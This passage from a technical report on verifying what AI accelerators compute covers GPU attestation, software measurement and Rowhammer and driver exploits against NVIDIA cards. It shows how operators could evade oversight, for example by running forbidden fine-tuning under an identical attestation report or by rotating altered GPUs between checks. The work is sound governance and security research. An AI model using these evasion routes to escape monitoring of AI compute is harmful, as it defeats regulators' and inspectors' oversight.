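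### Timing the GPU

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to check a GPU without relying on any key stored in it, using an A100, from the NVIDIA generation before the H100. A verifier in an enclave on the host's CPU sends the GPU a random challenge. A program on the GPU then computes a checksum over its own code, reading it in an order that depends on the challenge. The team tuned this program to keep all 108 of the GPU's multiprocessors fully busy, so that any extra instruction would slow it down. A correct answer that arrives on time is evidence that nobody has altered the GPU program. The GPU program then hashes the user's kernel and calls it directly, so an attacker has no chance to substitute another.

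The checksum closes the gap between checking and use for one GPU kernel, and the next kernel needs a new check. The checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, and the team set the alarm threshold at 0.4964 seconds. Adding a single instruction to the loop raised the time to at least 0.4966 seconds, only 0.2 milliseconds above the threshold. About 0.5% of runs of the unmodified checksum would also set off the alarm. To check the GPU's answer, the CPU had to compute the checksum too, which took 102 seconds on the team's Intel server and 21.6 seconds on an AMD one.

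Those results came from a version without one of SAGE's defences. An attacker can run an altered program while computing the checksum over an intact copy stored elsewhere. To prevent this, SAGE's code is meant to modify itself as it runs, but doing so cut the GPU's utilisation to 75% of its peak and made instructions added by an attacker harder to detect. Another variant restored full utilisation, but checking it took the Intel server 39 minutes. Ivanov and colleagues thought NVIDIA could solve the problem with a new instruction for clearing the GPU's instruction cache. SAGE also relies on a trusted GPU driver and requires the verifier to know the GPU's exact model and clock speed.

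Later work has used timing for other purposes. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (Doku and Dinda, 2025) used it to show that a small Arm computer had returned to a known state. The prototype needed about ten seconds to check 192 KB of memory, which indicates how badly the method scales. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses timing to identify which GPU a customer has rented, and calls confidential-computing attestation the stronger method where the hardware supports it.

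Other researchers have tried to extend the check to the computation itself. On microcontrollers, a *proof of execution* links a program's code, its output and the verifier's nonce. Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2025), in *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems*, require the code to stay unchanged from when it runs until the device measures it. Earlier schemes also forbade interruptions, which theirs allows. The nearest equivalent for GPUs is WarpGuard, which records the paths that programs take through their code on both the CPU and the GPU. Lindenmeier and colleagues built it for robots and similar machines and tested it on a small Jetson board. WarpGuard assumes that the operating system and GPU driver are trustworthy, so it can reveal an attack on an application, but an operator who controls the driver could falsify the record.

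The remedies give very different results against the change that lasts ten minutes in each hour:

| Remedy | Result over 24 hours | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Re-reading the boot hash | Never detects the change | Almost none |
| Reset before each job | Removes the change but leaves no record of it, and the attacker can repeat it | Lost working time |
| Hash of live memory, hourly at random | 98.7% chance of detection, if the attacker cannot see the check coming | Time spent hashing |
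| Record or register updated at every write | Detects the change at the next check | New hardware or a protected routine, and marks left by legitimate updates |
| Timed checksum, hourly at random | At best 98.7% | The whole GPU for about half a second, and much longer on the CPU |

### Checking many GPUs

Checking more than one machine creates a second gap, between the checks of different devices. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (Frolikov, Prapty and Kim, 2025) distinguishes this from the gap between two checks of the same device. Suppose a verifier hashes the live memory of GPU A at 10:00 and of GPU B at 10:10. An attacker keeps B altered until 10:05, then restores it and alters A. Both GPUs pass, although one or the other was altered at every moment. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, an operator could keep a small group altered at all times by restoring each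 GPU before its check and altering another that has already passed.

Frolikov and colleagues make all the devices start measuring at nearly the same time, using their clocks or, where they have none, their positions in the network. RATA needs no synchronisation because it records when each device's memory last changed. If three devices last changed at 09:00, 09:40 and 10:15, and the verifier sent its requests at 11:00, 11:02 and 11:05, then valid responses show that all three were in the approved state from 10:15 to 11:00. If one device had changed after 11:00, the verifier could not confirm any period when the whole group was in the approved state. Both methods depend on evidence about the devices' current memory, which boot hashes do not provide. Even if a verifier collected boot hashes from 10,000 GPUs in the same second, each hash would date from its own GPU's start-up.

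## Code loaded after boot: GPU kernels, models and user programs

Proving that an H100's firmware has not changed since boot would not show what the chip computed. The firmware manages the GPU, but *GPU kernels* do the AI arithmetic. These are programs that users load onto the compute cores after boot, and they are unrelated to an operating system's kernel. The measured firmware does not restrict which kernels run, so the constraint premise fails even without an attack.

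### From source code to a running kernel

NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* uses the example of a kernel that adds two lists of numbers, a and b, of length n. The GPU starts many threads, grouped into equal blocks, and each thread adds one pair:

index = thread number + block number × threads per block
if index < n, then c[index] = a[index] + b[index]

NVIDIA's compiler, nvcc, separates this code from the program's CPU code. It translates the kernel into PTX, an intermediate language for an idealised processor, and then into a *cubin*, machine code for particular GPUs. The finished program can hold several cubins and the PTX in a *fatbin*. When the program runs, NVIDIA's software picks a suitable version, copies it into GPU memory and sends a command to launch it. The table shows the whole path in confidential mode. Its copying and launching steps come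 from the reconstruction by Gu and colleagues.

| Step | What happens | Hash or signature |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | A programmer writes the kernel | None, unless the developer adds one |
| Intermediate code | nvcc produces PTX | None, unless the developer adds one |
| Machine code | nvcc or the GPU driver turns PTX into a cubin | None, unless the developer adds one |
| Copying | The CVM encrypts the code, and the GPU decrypts it into protected memory | An authentication tag, which the GPU checks |
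| Launch | The CVM sends a command with the kernel's arguments and the number of threads | A keyed hash can protect the command on its way |
| Execution | The compute cores run the kernel | None |

The CVM computes the authentication tag with a session key that it shares with the GPU, so a valid tag shows only that the code came from the CVM and that nobody altered it on the way. The CVM can compute a valid tag for any kernel, and the attestation report does not include the tag.

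NVIDIA's software also doesn't check that the kernel it launches is the intended one, as Lindenmeier and colleagues point out. In their example, an attacker swaps a robot's obstacle detector for another genuine program that usually finds no obstacle. Checking hashes against an approved list wouldn't catch the swap, because both programs would be on the list. An attacker can also change a result without changing any code, by altering the launch settings. Suppose the list-adding kernel has to add 1,000 pairs. Four blocks of 256 threads are enough, but if an attacker reduces the number of blocks to two, the kernel adds only the first 512 pairs and leaves the other 488 results as whatever the memory held before.

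The machine code may not exist until the program runs. In NVIDIA's example, a fatbin contains cubins for three older types of GPU, along with PTX. An H100 cannot run any of the cubins, so the driver compiles the PTX when the program starts or first uses the code. A hash of the program file would cover the PTX but not the resulting machine code, which depends on the driver. Since the GPU's report gives only the driver's version number, a tampered driver could compile approved PTX into machine code that does something else.

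### Why genuine firmware runs any kernel

*Part II* of a study of hardware-enabled guarantees (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) contrasts signed firmware with ordinary software, which anyone can easily modify or replace. The H100 requires signatures for its firmware but not for GPU kernels. NVIDIA could hardly sign every kernel in advance, because customers write their own and tools such as OpenAI's Triton generate new ones automatically.

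Even a GPU that refused unsigned kernels would leave a wide choice of computations. Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input X by a matrix of weights W. Serving a model needs only this step:

Y = XW

Training also works out how the error changes with the weights and with the input, and then adjusts the weights slightly. If G stands for these rates of change and η for the step size, the extra steps are

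G_W = Xᵀ G_Y
G_X = G_Y Wᵀ
W ← W − η G_W

A single approved matrix-multiplication kernel could do three of the four calculations, and the fourth is little more than adding two lists. To permit serving but forbid training, the GPU would have to control how programs combine kernels, and that combination depends on instructions from the CPU.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that modified firmware could also stop an accelerator from running unless its manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews an authorisation. That would give a regulator some power over the operator, but the regulator would still need other evidence of what the chip had been computing to decide whether to renew.

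### Two jobs with the same report

Suppose a company declares that one of its H100s only serves an approved chatbot. This is true until noon, when an employee stops the chatbot and starts fine-tuning a forbidden model (training it further on new data). The employee does not reset the GPU or change its firmware. An inspector requests a report during each job and checks both reports against the results that NVIDIA defines. The version numbers below are samples from NVIDIA's documentation.

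| Result | Serving the approved model | Fine-tuning the forbidden model |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware model | H100 | H100 |
| Unique identifier | This GPU's | This GPU's |
| Driver version | 550.90.07 | 550.90.07 |
| VBIOS version | 96.00.9F.00.01 | 96.00.9F.00.01 |
| Certificates | Valid | Valid |
| Secure boot | On | On |
| Debugging | Off | Off |
| Measurements match reference values | Yes | Yes |
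| Nonce | Chosen by the inspector | Chosen by the inspector |
| Kernels, container, model, data | No such field | No such field |

The reports can be identical except for the nonce and the signature over it, which differ only because the inspector sent a new number. A user on NVIDIA's developer forum asked in *Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran* whether attestation could identify the process, container or model on the GPU at a given time. NVIDIA's list has no entry for any of them. Google Cloud's interface for NVIDIA attestation has similar fields to NVIDIA's, such as the GPU's architecture, identifier and driver version.

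### Hashing the whole software image

Evidence that distinguishes the two jobs has to come from the software that controls the GPU. One option is to package the operating system, driver and AI software into a single disk image and have the CPU include the image's hash in the CVM's attestation report. This would also cover the driver code that the GPU's report omits. The forum user with the modified driver concluded in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* that the driver would have to be checked from the CPU side, perhaps with the Linux feature dm-verity.

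dm-verity divides a disk into small blocks and hashes each one, then hashes groups of those hashes, and so on up to a single root hash. If the measured start-up settings contain the root hash, the operating system can check every block as it reads it, and an altered file will fail the check. With 4 KB blocks and 32-byte hashes, the extra data takes up about 0.8% of the image's size. The disk has to be read-only, and any update produces a new root hash for the verifier to approve.

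Settings need to be measured, just as files do. Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private AI service and stressed that gaps in measurement were a source of vulnerabilities. Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI computing, ties a configuration file to the measured start-up command. A small measured program runs first, enforces the configuration, collects the GPU's attestation report and adds the result to the CPU's evidence.

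The persistence premise can still fail if an attacker takes over the operating system after launch. Even without an attack, an image that contains general-purpose training software can run either of the example jobs. Gloria Z recommends an image that contains only an operating-system kernel, a start-up program and the application, with no command shell, remote login or package manager. Such an image can satisfy the constraint premise to the extent that the application itself is restricted, but it makes the machine harder to repair and adapt.

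### Recording programs as they load

An operator who needs to change software between jobs could instead record each program before it starts. Intel TDX gives a CVM *runtime measurement registers*, which software inside the CVM can extend after launch. AI companies often distribute software as *containers*, packages that hold a program with the libraries and files it needs. A container's digest is a hash of a list of its contents' hashes, so it identifies every file inside.

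In the toy example from the first section, the register holds 95 after an intact boot. Suppose the chatbot's container has the fingerprint 31 and the fine-tuning container has 55. Loading the chatbot changes the register to 25, because 9531 leaves a remainder of 25 when divided by 97. If the employee then loads the fine-tuning container, the register changes to 33. Only a restart could bring back 25. An inspector who finds 25 in the evening therefore learns that the program that loads containers has not recorded a second container in this CVM.

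A loader's log of container digests is better evidence of what ran after boot than the GPU's report, but the loader has to make an entry every time. An administrator who can start a program without the loader can avoid the log. The digest also doesn't cover launch settings or anything the container downloads later, which the loader would have to record separately. A start time in the log shows when a container loaded, but not how long it used the GPU.

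The Integrity Measurement Architecture, the Linux log that also records extensions to the operating-system kernel, can hash individual programs and libraries as the system opens them. It gives more detail than a container digest and covers files added later, but the log is long and the verifier needs an approved hash for every file in it. Programs may also load in a different order each time, which makes the final register value hard to predict, so the verifier has to check the entries one by one. Because the log only covers files, it would miss machine code that the GPU driver compiles in memory.

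### Checking a kernel before it runs

A verifier can sometimes approve a program without recognising it. *Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that analyses a kernel's machine code when it loads and rejects it unless it meets safety rules. The kernel must access memory only within permitted regions, must not read leftover values from registers, and may jump only to valid points in its own code.

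One example is a kernel that fills part of memory with a number. It may run in up to 128 blocks of 256 threads, or 32,768 threads, and each thread writes four bytes. The kernel can therefore write at most 131,072 bytes beyond its starting address. If the program's private memory extends at least that far beyond the starting address, no thread can write past the end. A protected monitor inside the CVM checks the address and thread count at every launch, so the proof holds for the settings in use.

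Mai and colleagues tested Honeycomb with 23 applications on an AMD graphics card and found that it added about 2% to the running time of language-model workloads. Developers have to rewrite kernels that choose a jump's destination while running, and add checks where one memory lookup determines the address of another. Honeycomb rejects code that modifies itself. The full design uses AMD's enclave protection for the separate virtual machine that contains the GPU, but the team had not yet enabled it in the prototype.

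Honeycomb's rules check whether a kernel is safe, not what it is used for. Among the 23 applications, Honeycomb handled both running a language model called BERT and training a small GPT model, and it would also accept both jobs in the chatbot example. However, every kernel goes through its monitor before launch, and the monitor permits only those that have passed the checks, so a developer could extend it to compare kernels with an approved list or write their hashes to a register.

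### An accelerator that attests each job

The attestation in Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2022), in *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs*, comes closest to what an inspector wants from the chip itself. The IPU is an AI accelerator made by the British company Graphcore. A team from Microsoft and Graphcore added a security chip and encryption hardware to it, so that it can attest to a single job:

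1. The model's developer compiles the job into a program and a *manifest*, a file that describes it, then encrypts the program.
2. The security chip cuts off the host computer's access to the IPU, clears the IPU's memory and measures its settings.
3. The chip signs a report that covers the settings, the manifest and the identities of everyone supplying code or data.
4. These parties check the report and, if satisfied, send their decryption keys to the chip.
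5. The IPU loads the program, checks its hash against the manifest and runs it.

The report is informative because the IPU's compiler decides in advance what each of the 1,472 cores will do and when data will move, so the program fixes the whole course of the computation. Vaswani and colleagues note that on a GPU, the driver and other host software stay in control throughout. Serving a model and fine-tuning one would require different IPU programs and so produce different reports. Parties who distrust each other can each review the source code, compile it and check that they get the same program and manifest.

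The additions took up less than 1% of the chip's area. The team trained three small image-recognition models. With protection, the largest took 3% longer to train (1,123 seconds instead of 1,089). The smallest took 58% longer, mostly because of the time needed to set up the encryption hardware. That setup time would matter little in a training run lasting weeks.

The prototype used only one IPU, while frontier models need thousands of accelerators, and it omitted the hash check in step 5. Its security chip was a separate part on the circuit board, which left the connection between the chip and the IPU open to physical attack. The team considered these problems fixable in later versions.

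Attesting one job at a time also leaves other jobs unchecked. The IPU has a normal mode that produces no such report, so an operator could attest to an approved job and then run a forbidden one in normal mode. An inspector would need to know that the chip had never left the protected mode, or have a record of every time it did. The scheme also assumes that each party's data can be trusted. This is reasonable when a hospital contributes patient records, but an inspector may be worried about what the data contains.

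### Code and instructions that arrive as data

Many programs read further instructions that determine what they do. A Python interpreter has the same hash whether it runs a script that serves a model or one that trains it. NVIDIA's *NVCC* guide distinguishes compiling in advance with nvcc from compiling while a program runs, which is done with another NVIDIA tool, nvrtc. Until nvrtc compiles a new kernel, the kernel's source code is only text in memory.

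A developer can remove interpreters and compilers from the image, but AI software would then lose much of the flexibility and some of the speed it gets from generating kernels to suit the hardware. Alternatively, the measured software could hash every script before running it. It could also check machine code at launch, after any compilation. WarpGuard, by Lindenmeier and colleagues, does this. It identifies each kernel by its contents and compares the kernel and its thread counts with the kernels and settings allowed at that point in the program. This method still requires trusting the GPU driver.

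Model weights raise a similar problem. Software for serving models will load any weights in a compatible format, so a hash of the software does not identify the model. Hashing the weights as well takes little time. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each occupies 140 GB, which would take 70 seconds to hash at 2 GB a second. Deciding exactly what to hash is harder. Gloria Z warns that a scheme that leaves the order of the values unclear could give two different models the same hash.

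For example, suppose a file contains the weights 1, 2, 3, 4. Software that fills a two-by-two matrix row by row gets the matrix on the left below, and software that fills it column by column gets the one on the right:

| Row by row | Column by column |
|---|---|
| 1 2 | 1 3 |
| 3 4 | 2 4 |

Multiplying each matrix by the column (1, 0) gives (1, 3) on the left and (1, 2) on the right. The models differ even though the file and its hash are the same, so the hash has to cover the shape and order of the weights as well as their values. Many operators also convert weights to a less precise format to save memory, and a hash taken before the conversion would not reveal changes made during it.

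Even a correct hash of both software and weights doesn't show what the model did, because its output also depends on the prompts. The same approved model can summarise a report or help plan a cyberattack. If it has a tool for running code, it can write a training script and start it. Gloria Z proposes that the measured software pass every request through safety filters and keep a log, so that an auditor could verify that the filters are present without reading users' conversations. The measurement would then show that requests went through a filter, but not whether the filter caught every harmful one.

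### From a hash to a program's behaviour

A verifier who did not write the program cannot determine how it behaves from a matching hash alone. Somebody also has to examine the source code and show that the measured program came from it.

Examining the source code is a large task. Mai and colleagues report that AMD's GPU driver and its compiler have two million lines each. While building Honeycomb, they found five security bugs in the driver, and AMD's developers confirmed all five. A reviewer who approves a program may have missed such a bug, or a deliberate flaw that looks like one. Smaller programs are easier to review, which is another reason to strip down the software image.

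The program a company runs could differ from the source code that was reviewed. A *reproducible build* makes such a difference detectable, because compiling the same source always produces exactly the same file. The developer has to use fixed versions of the compiler, libraries and build scripts, and remove details that vary, such as timestamps. Anyone with the source can then compile it and compare the file's hash with the one in the attestation report. Gloria Z notes that full reproducibility is still unusual. A common substitute is a build service, such as GitHub Actions, that signs a statement of what it compiled, but the verifier then has to trust the service.

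A *transparency log* is a public list of released programs that the publisher can add to but cannot secretly edit, because hashes link its contents. If users' devices refuse any program missing from the log, an operator cannot quietly give one person a special version that copies their data. An entry lets reviewers find and examine the program, and leaves permanent evidence if they later discover something wrong, but it does not mean that the program is safe.

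Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple promised to publish the software image of every production build and record the releases in a transparency log (quoted in Willison 2024). A user's device encrypts its request key so that only servers whose attested measurements match a logged release can decrypt it. The design described in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also rules out loading additional software while a server runs, even by Apple's staff during an outage. The boot measurement is therefore much more informative about what the server later runs than it would be on a machine that accepts new programs.

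Outsiders can inspect the published images, but Apple has released source code for only some components. It also provides a version that researchers can run on a Mac. According to AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe*, this version differs slightly from the code on the servers. Apple also commissioned an outside audit of its controls over the system that provisions the servers. The audit provides evidence about procedures that a hash cannot cover, but readers have to trust the auditor.

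Apple's scheme works better for users than for inspectors. A phone can enforce the rule by refusing to send data to an unlisted server, but an inspector has nothing comparable to withhold. The log also lists only what Apple released, not what else a data centre might be running. A company or state developing secret models would also be unlikely to publish its software. It might let inspectors review the code in private, but Gloria Z leaves open whether they could judge it properly if the model's design stayed hidden.

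The service's hardware has changed as well, from the Apple chips and operating system it was originally designed around. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new Siri uses a custom version of Google's Gemini model and NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that some Apple features now run on Google's servers. A Blackwell GPU's report does not identify the kernels or the model, so a phone applying the same rule to these servers would depend on measurements of the CPU software that controls the GPU.

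## Taking over measured firmware and drivers while they run

A measured software image can restrict what a GPU runs only while that software works as its developers intended. Drivers and firmware contain bugs, and an attacker who exploits one can make approved code do something else. Often the attacker changes only the data the code relies on. The boot record stays the same in either case, because nothing has extended the register.

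An attacker can exploit a bug in the driver, which directs the GPU from the CPU, or in the firmware of the small processors that manage the chip. A program on the GPU can also corrupt memory it has no permission to write to by exploiting the physics of the memory chips. Researchers have demonstrated this attack on several NVIDIA cards since 2025, and in one case combined it with driver bugs to take over the whole computer.

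### Bugs in the driver

Part of the GPU driver runs inside the operating system's kernel, which controls everything else on the machine. This part handles requests from ordinary programs and messages from the GPU, and a mistake in handling either can let an attacker overwrite the kernel's memory. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier attacks of both kinds. On phones, flaws in the drivers for Arm and Qualcomm GPUs let unprivileged apps corrupt kernel memory. In the Thunderclap project, researchers used a custom device attached to a computer to exploit flaws in the operating system.

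GPUBreach reports dozens of places, found by manual inspection, where NVIDIA's driver uses values from the GPU without checking them. The driver and the GPU exchange messages through shared buffers in the computer's main memory. Normally only the GPU's management hardware writes the GPU's side of these messages, and the driver trusts what it finds there. In one case, the driver copied as many messages as the GPU specified, even when they overflowed the space reserved for them and overwrote neighbouring kernel data. Some checks on other values existed only in debugging builds of the driver, not in released versions.

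The attack on the driver worked across versions 545.23.08 to 580.95.05, a range that includes 550.90.07, the version in the previous section's example of two jobs with the same report. A verifier can use the version number to reject drivers with known flaws, but the number doesn't help with unreported flaws or show whether anyone has exploited a known one.

The team attacked ordinary machines and says it does not know how confidential computing would affect its attack. In confidential mode, taking over the driver would mean taking over the CVM that contains it. If the attack worked there, it would undermine more than the GPU, because the software in the CVM also keeps the log of containers and hashes the model weights. An attacker who controlled that software could run an unapproved job and leave it out of the log. The earlier register values would remain but would no longer be a complete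 record.

### Bugs in the firmware

The GSP, the processor that manages the GPU's resources, receives requests from the driver. If its firmware mishandled a malformed request, an attacker might be able to take control of the firmware. The hardware lock that NVIDIA describes would stop the attacker from rewriting the firmware's code, but might not stop them from corrupting its working data so that it runs its existing instructions in the wrong order.

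An attacker who controlled the GSP might also be able to use or copy the attestation key, if the GSP's firmware signs the attestation report as described in the answer on NVIDIA's developer forum. The key secrecy premise would then fail along with persistence. Even after NVIDIA fixed the bug, a stolen key would remain useful until verifiers stopped accepting the old firmware.

In GPUBreach, the attackers wrote false messages into the shared buffer, and the driver treated them as coming from the GSP. The GSP's firmware kept running normally, so the attack is not evidence that anyone can take over the GSP. The team found the bugs in NVIDIA's open kernel driver by reading its public source code. Outsiders have much less opportunity to look for bugs in the GSP's closed firmware, so a lack of published attacks would be weak evidence that the firmware is sound.

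### How Rowhammer flips bits

Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Because the charge leaks away, the chip has to refresh every row regularly. In GDDR6, a type of memory common in workstation and gaming cards, this happens at least once every 32 milliseconds. Reading one row over and over makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak faster. If a program does this enough times before the next refresh, some of the bits in those rows flip. This technique, called *Rowhammer*, lets a program change memory belonging to another program, or to the driver, without writing to it.

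Memory makers have added a defence that looks for heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. Attackers get around it by reading many other rows as decoys, which leaves less time for the row that does the damage. Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. GDDR6 receives a refresh command about every 1.9 microseconds, so the number of commands in each 32-millisecond period is

32,000 / 1.9 ≈ 16,800

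The first attack on GPU memory read the damaging row once per command, or about 16,800 times per period. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many reads it took to flip the most vulnerable bits on four cards and found minimums between 12,300 and 15,800. The first attack only just exceeded these minimums, and it flipped very few bits. GPUThor's attack averaged 6.6 reads per command, or about 110,000 per period, and flipped thousands of times as many bits.

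### From eight flipped bits to control of the host

The first attack came from the University of Toronto. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped up to eight bits across four banks (separately operated blocks of memory) on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6. They used the flips to damage the weights of image-recognition models belonging to another user of the same GPU. They report that a single flip could reduce a model's accuracy from about 80% to below 1%. One bit can matter this much because computers store fractions using an exponent. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the exponent's highest bit turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768.

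A model that suddenly stops working is easy to notice, and hashing the weights again would reveal the change. Three attacks published in 2026, which The Hacker News (2026) reported together in April, instead targeted the GPU's *page tables*, which determine where in physical memory each program's data is and so keep programs apart. Suppose an entry sends a program to page 5, or 0101 in binary. If the first bit flips, the entry becomes 1101 and sends the program to page 13, which may belong to someone else. If page 13 holds part of a page table, the program can edit that table and give itself access to all of the GPU's memory.

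*GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) tested 25 GPUs and found that nearly all of its RTX A6000 cards were vulnerable. Its method flipped an average of 129 bits per bank. An unprivileged program could use one corrupted page table to read and write all of the GPU's memory, and then all of the host computer's. *GeForge* (Wan, Guo and colleagues) also reached the host's memory, and showed that the RTX 3060, a popular gaming card, is vulnerable too. Tom's Hardware reports that *GeForge* produced 1,171 bit flips on the RTX 3060 and 202 on an RTX A6000.

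Both attacks on the host required turning off the *IOMMU*, a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach. GPUBreach worked with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU has to let the GPU reach the driver's shared buffers so that the two can communicate, and Lin and colleagues used those buffers to exploit values the driver did not check. They searched six memory banks of an RTX A6000 for about 21 hours and found 34 bit flips, nine of which were usable. They then needed 17 seconds on average to take control of the GPU's memory. From there, they gained full administrator rights on the host.

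They also demonstrated attacks that stayed within the GPU. In one, they recovered another program's secret encryption key in 44 of 1,000 trials, although each key was in GPU memory for less than a millisecond. In another, they altered one instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, after the library had loaded. The accuracy of five image-recognition models fell from 57–80% to about 0.1%, no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories, while running times changed by less than 7%.

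The cuBLAS experiment did not change the library file on disk, so the file's hash would still match, as would the container's digest and any hash of the kernel made when it first loaded. Hashing the code in GPU memory just before each launch, as SAGE does, could detect the change. The experiment made the models useless, but an attacker with the same access could replace the code with working code that does a different job.

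The table compares these attacks with GPUThor. The flip counts come from different amounts of memory and searching, so they show the trend only roughly.

| Attack | Cards | Flips reported | Most serious result | Error correction | IOMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | Up to 8 in four banks | Ruined another user's model | Off | Not relevant |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | Mainly RTX A6000 | 129 per bank | Access to all host memory | Off | Off |
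| GeForge (2026) | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | 1,171 and 202 | Control of the host | Off | Off |
| GPUBreach (2026) | RTX A6000 | 34 in six banks | Control of the host | Off | On |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 72,000–377,000 per GB | Control of the host | On, for one card | On |

### What GPUThor did to error correction

*Error-correcting code* (ECC) memory stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair small errors. Until GPUThor, turning on ECC stopped every published Rowhammer attack on GPUs. A simple code that stores each bit four times shows how it works and where it fails. The code stores 0 as 0000 and 1 as 1111, and repairs an error by choosing whichever is closer to what it finds. Suppose the original bit is 0:

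| Bits flipped | Memory holds | What the hardware does |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0001 | Restores 0000 |
| Two | 0011 | Detects an error but cannot tell which value was right |
| Three | 0111 | "Restores" 1111, which is wrong |

NVIDIA's code adds less extra data, which Lin and colleagues inferred to be one byte for every 16 bytes, but it has the same limits. It repairs one flipped bit and detects two. Three flips can look like one, in which case the hardware changes a fourth bit, logs a successful repair and continues.

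The earlier attacks rarely flipped two bits close enough together to cause trouble. GPUThor concentrated its reads on the damaging rows, and with ECC off it produced between 72,000 flips per gigabyte on the RTX A4000 and 377,000 on the RTX A5000. The best attacks on CPU memory reach about 550,000. Across four banks on each of the four cards, GPUThor found 387 places where two flips fell within the same 16 bytes, and two where three did.

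The paper reports that the attack gave administrator control of the host with ECC on, but the team tested this on only one card, an RTX A6000 in its own laboratory. The cloud provider that supplied the other cards did not let customers turn ECC on. The paper contradicts two press accounts of what happened with ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* states that the attack gave administrator control of the host on all four cards. Root (2026), in *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, states that the researchers could not demonstrate running code of their choice.

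In four banks of the RTX A6000, the team produced 94 double errors and one triple error with ECC on. Combined with the driver bugs from GPUBreach, the triple error was enough to take over the host even with the IOMMU on. Double errors were harder to exploit because the GPU detects them and stops all running programs. This takes about 10 milliseconds, during which a program can still use the corrupted page table. The team took over the host in that time, but only with the IOMMU off and assuming the attacker already knew where certain kernel data was. Of the 94 double errors, 26 were in suitable places.

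ECC therefore slowed the attack but did not stop it. With ECC off, the full attack on the RTX A6000 took 1.1 minutes. With ECC on, finding usable errors took about four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes. The strongest result rests on a single triple error on one card. But the search covered only four banks, about 1% of that card's memory, so an attacker with more time could search much more of it.

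Even when a double error doesn't give the attacker control, it crashes the GPU. The RTX A6000 suffered 23.5 such crashes per bank in a day of hammering, or one every 1.02 hours. If recovery takes 0.3 hours, a figure from an earlier study of cloud GPUs, the fraction of time lost is

0.3 / (1.02 + 0.3) ≈ 22.7%

Each crash also forces a reset, after which the GPU boots with fresh measurements that contain no sign of what happened. Some evidence remains, because the GPU permanently retires a row of memory after a double error, and the card marks itself as faulty when one bank runs out of spare rows. The RTX A6000 reached that point within 18 hours. An inspector could treat an unusual number of retired rows as a reason to investigate, although memory also wears out naturally.

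### Data-centre GPUs

All the cards on which these teams flipped bits use GDDR6. The GPUs that train and serve large models mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Lin and colleagues tried GPUHammer on an A100 with HBM2e and saw no flips, and GPUThor produced none on an A30 with HBM2. NVIDIA told CyberInsider (2026) that the HBM2e and GDDR6X devices tested showed none. GPUThor also failed to flip bits on several newer cards with GDDR6, so memory type alone doesn't determine the outcome.

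These negative results are weaker than they look. Some HBM chips have internal error correction, which could repair flips before they are observed. GPUThor also designed its method around the defence in one generation of GDDR6, and a different defence might have a different weakness. Early tests can also miss most of the flips. In GPUThor's comparison of the two methods on four banks of an RTX A6000, GPUHammer found 22 flips and GPUThor found 57,247.

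The GPUThor paper argues that the A100's error correction would not stop an attack that produced silent triple errors, because it has the same limits as the RTX A6000's. The Next Web treats whether the attack works on the A100 as an open question, but it does not work there yet, since nobody has shown even a single bit flip on that GPU. GPUThor's tests did not include an H100 or a Blackwell GPU. Newer HBM and GDDR7 chips have internal error correction, which the GPUThor team expects to hide some errors but not to rule out attacks that flip several bits at once.

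Rowhammer is therefore a plausible risk for an H100, but nobody has demonstrated it. The driver bugs are a more immediate concern because they do not depend on the type of memory. GPUBreach could not flip bits on an L4, a server GPU, so it simulated a flip and found that the rest of its attack on the host still worked. An attacker who found another way to control the GPU's memory could use the same bugs.

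### NVIDIA's response

NVIDIA has published two notices on these attacks. TechRadar's *Nvidia warns users some GPUs could be at risk of damaging cyberattack* covers the July 2025 notice, which followed GPUHammer. OSG (2026), which pools computing for researchers, summarised the August 2026 notice for its members.

| Notice | Component | Effect | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | GDDR6 memory | Flipped bits that ruin a model's accuracy | Turn on ECC |
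| August 2026 | GPU memory, including memory with ECC | Crashes and administrator control of the host | Use ECC and the IOMMU together, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, review how users share GPUs, and choose data-centre products where security matters most |

The first notice's advice was sound for the attacks known at the time, but GPUThor made it outdated within about a year. According to OSG, the second notice warns against treating ECC as a complete solution, and a driver update can't fully fix the problem because it lies in the hardware. The GPUBreach team reported its findings to NVIDIA in November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice.

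NVIDIA could fix some of the weaknesses with software changes. GPUBreach recommends that the driver copy every message from the GPU to a safe place and check the copy before using it, which would block the route to the host. The driver could also keep page tables in a separate region of memory, away from rows that users can hammer. Preventing the bit flips would take new hardware, such as memory that counts how often programs read each row. A GPU could also store a cryptographic code with each page-table entry to detect any change, however many bits flipped.

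### Error correction, isolation and single tenancy

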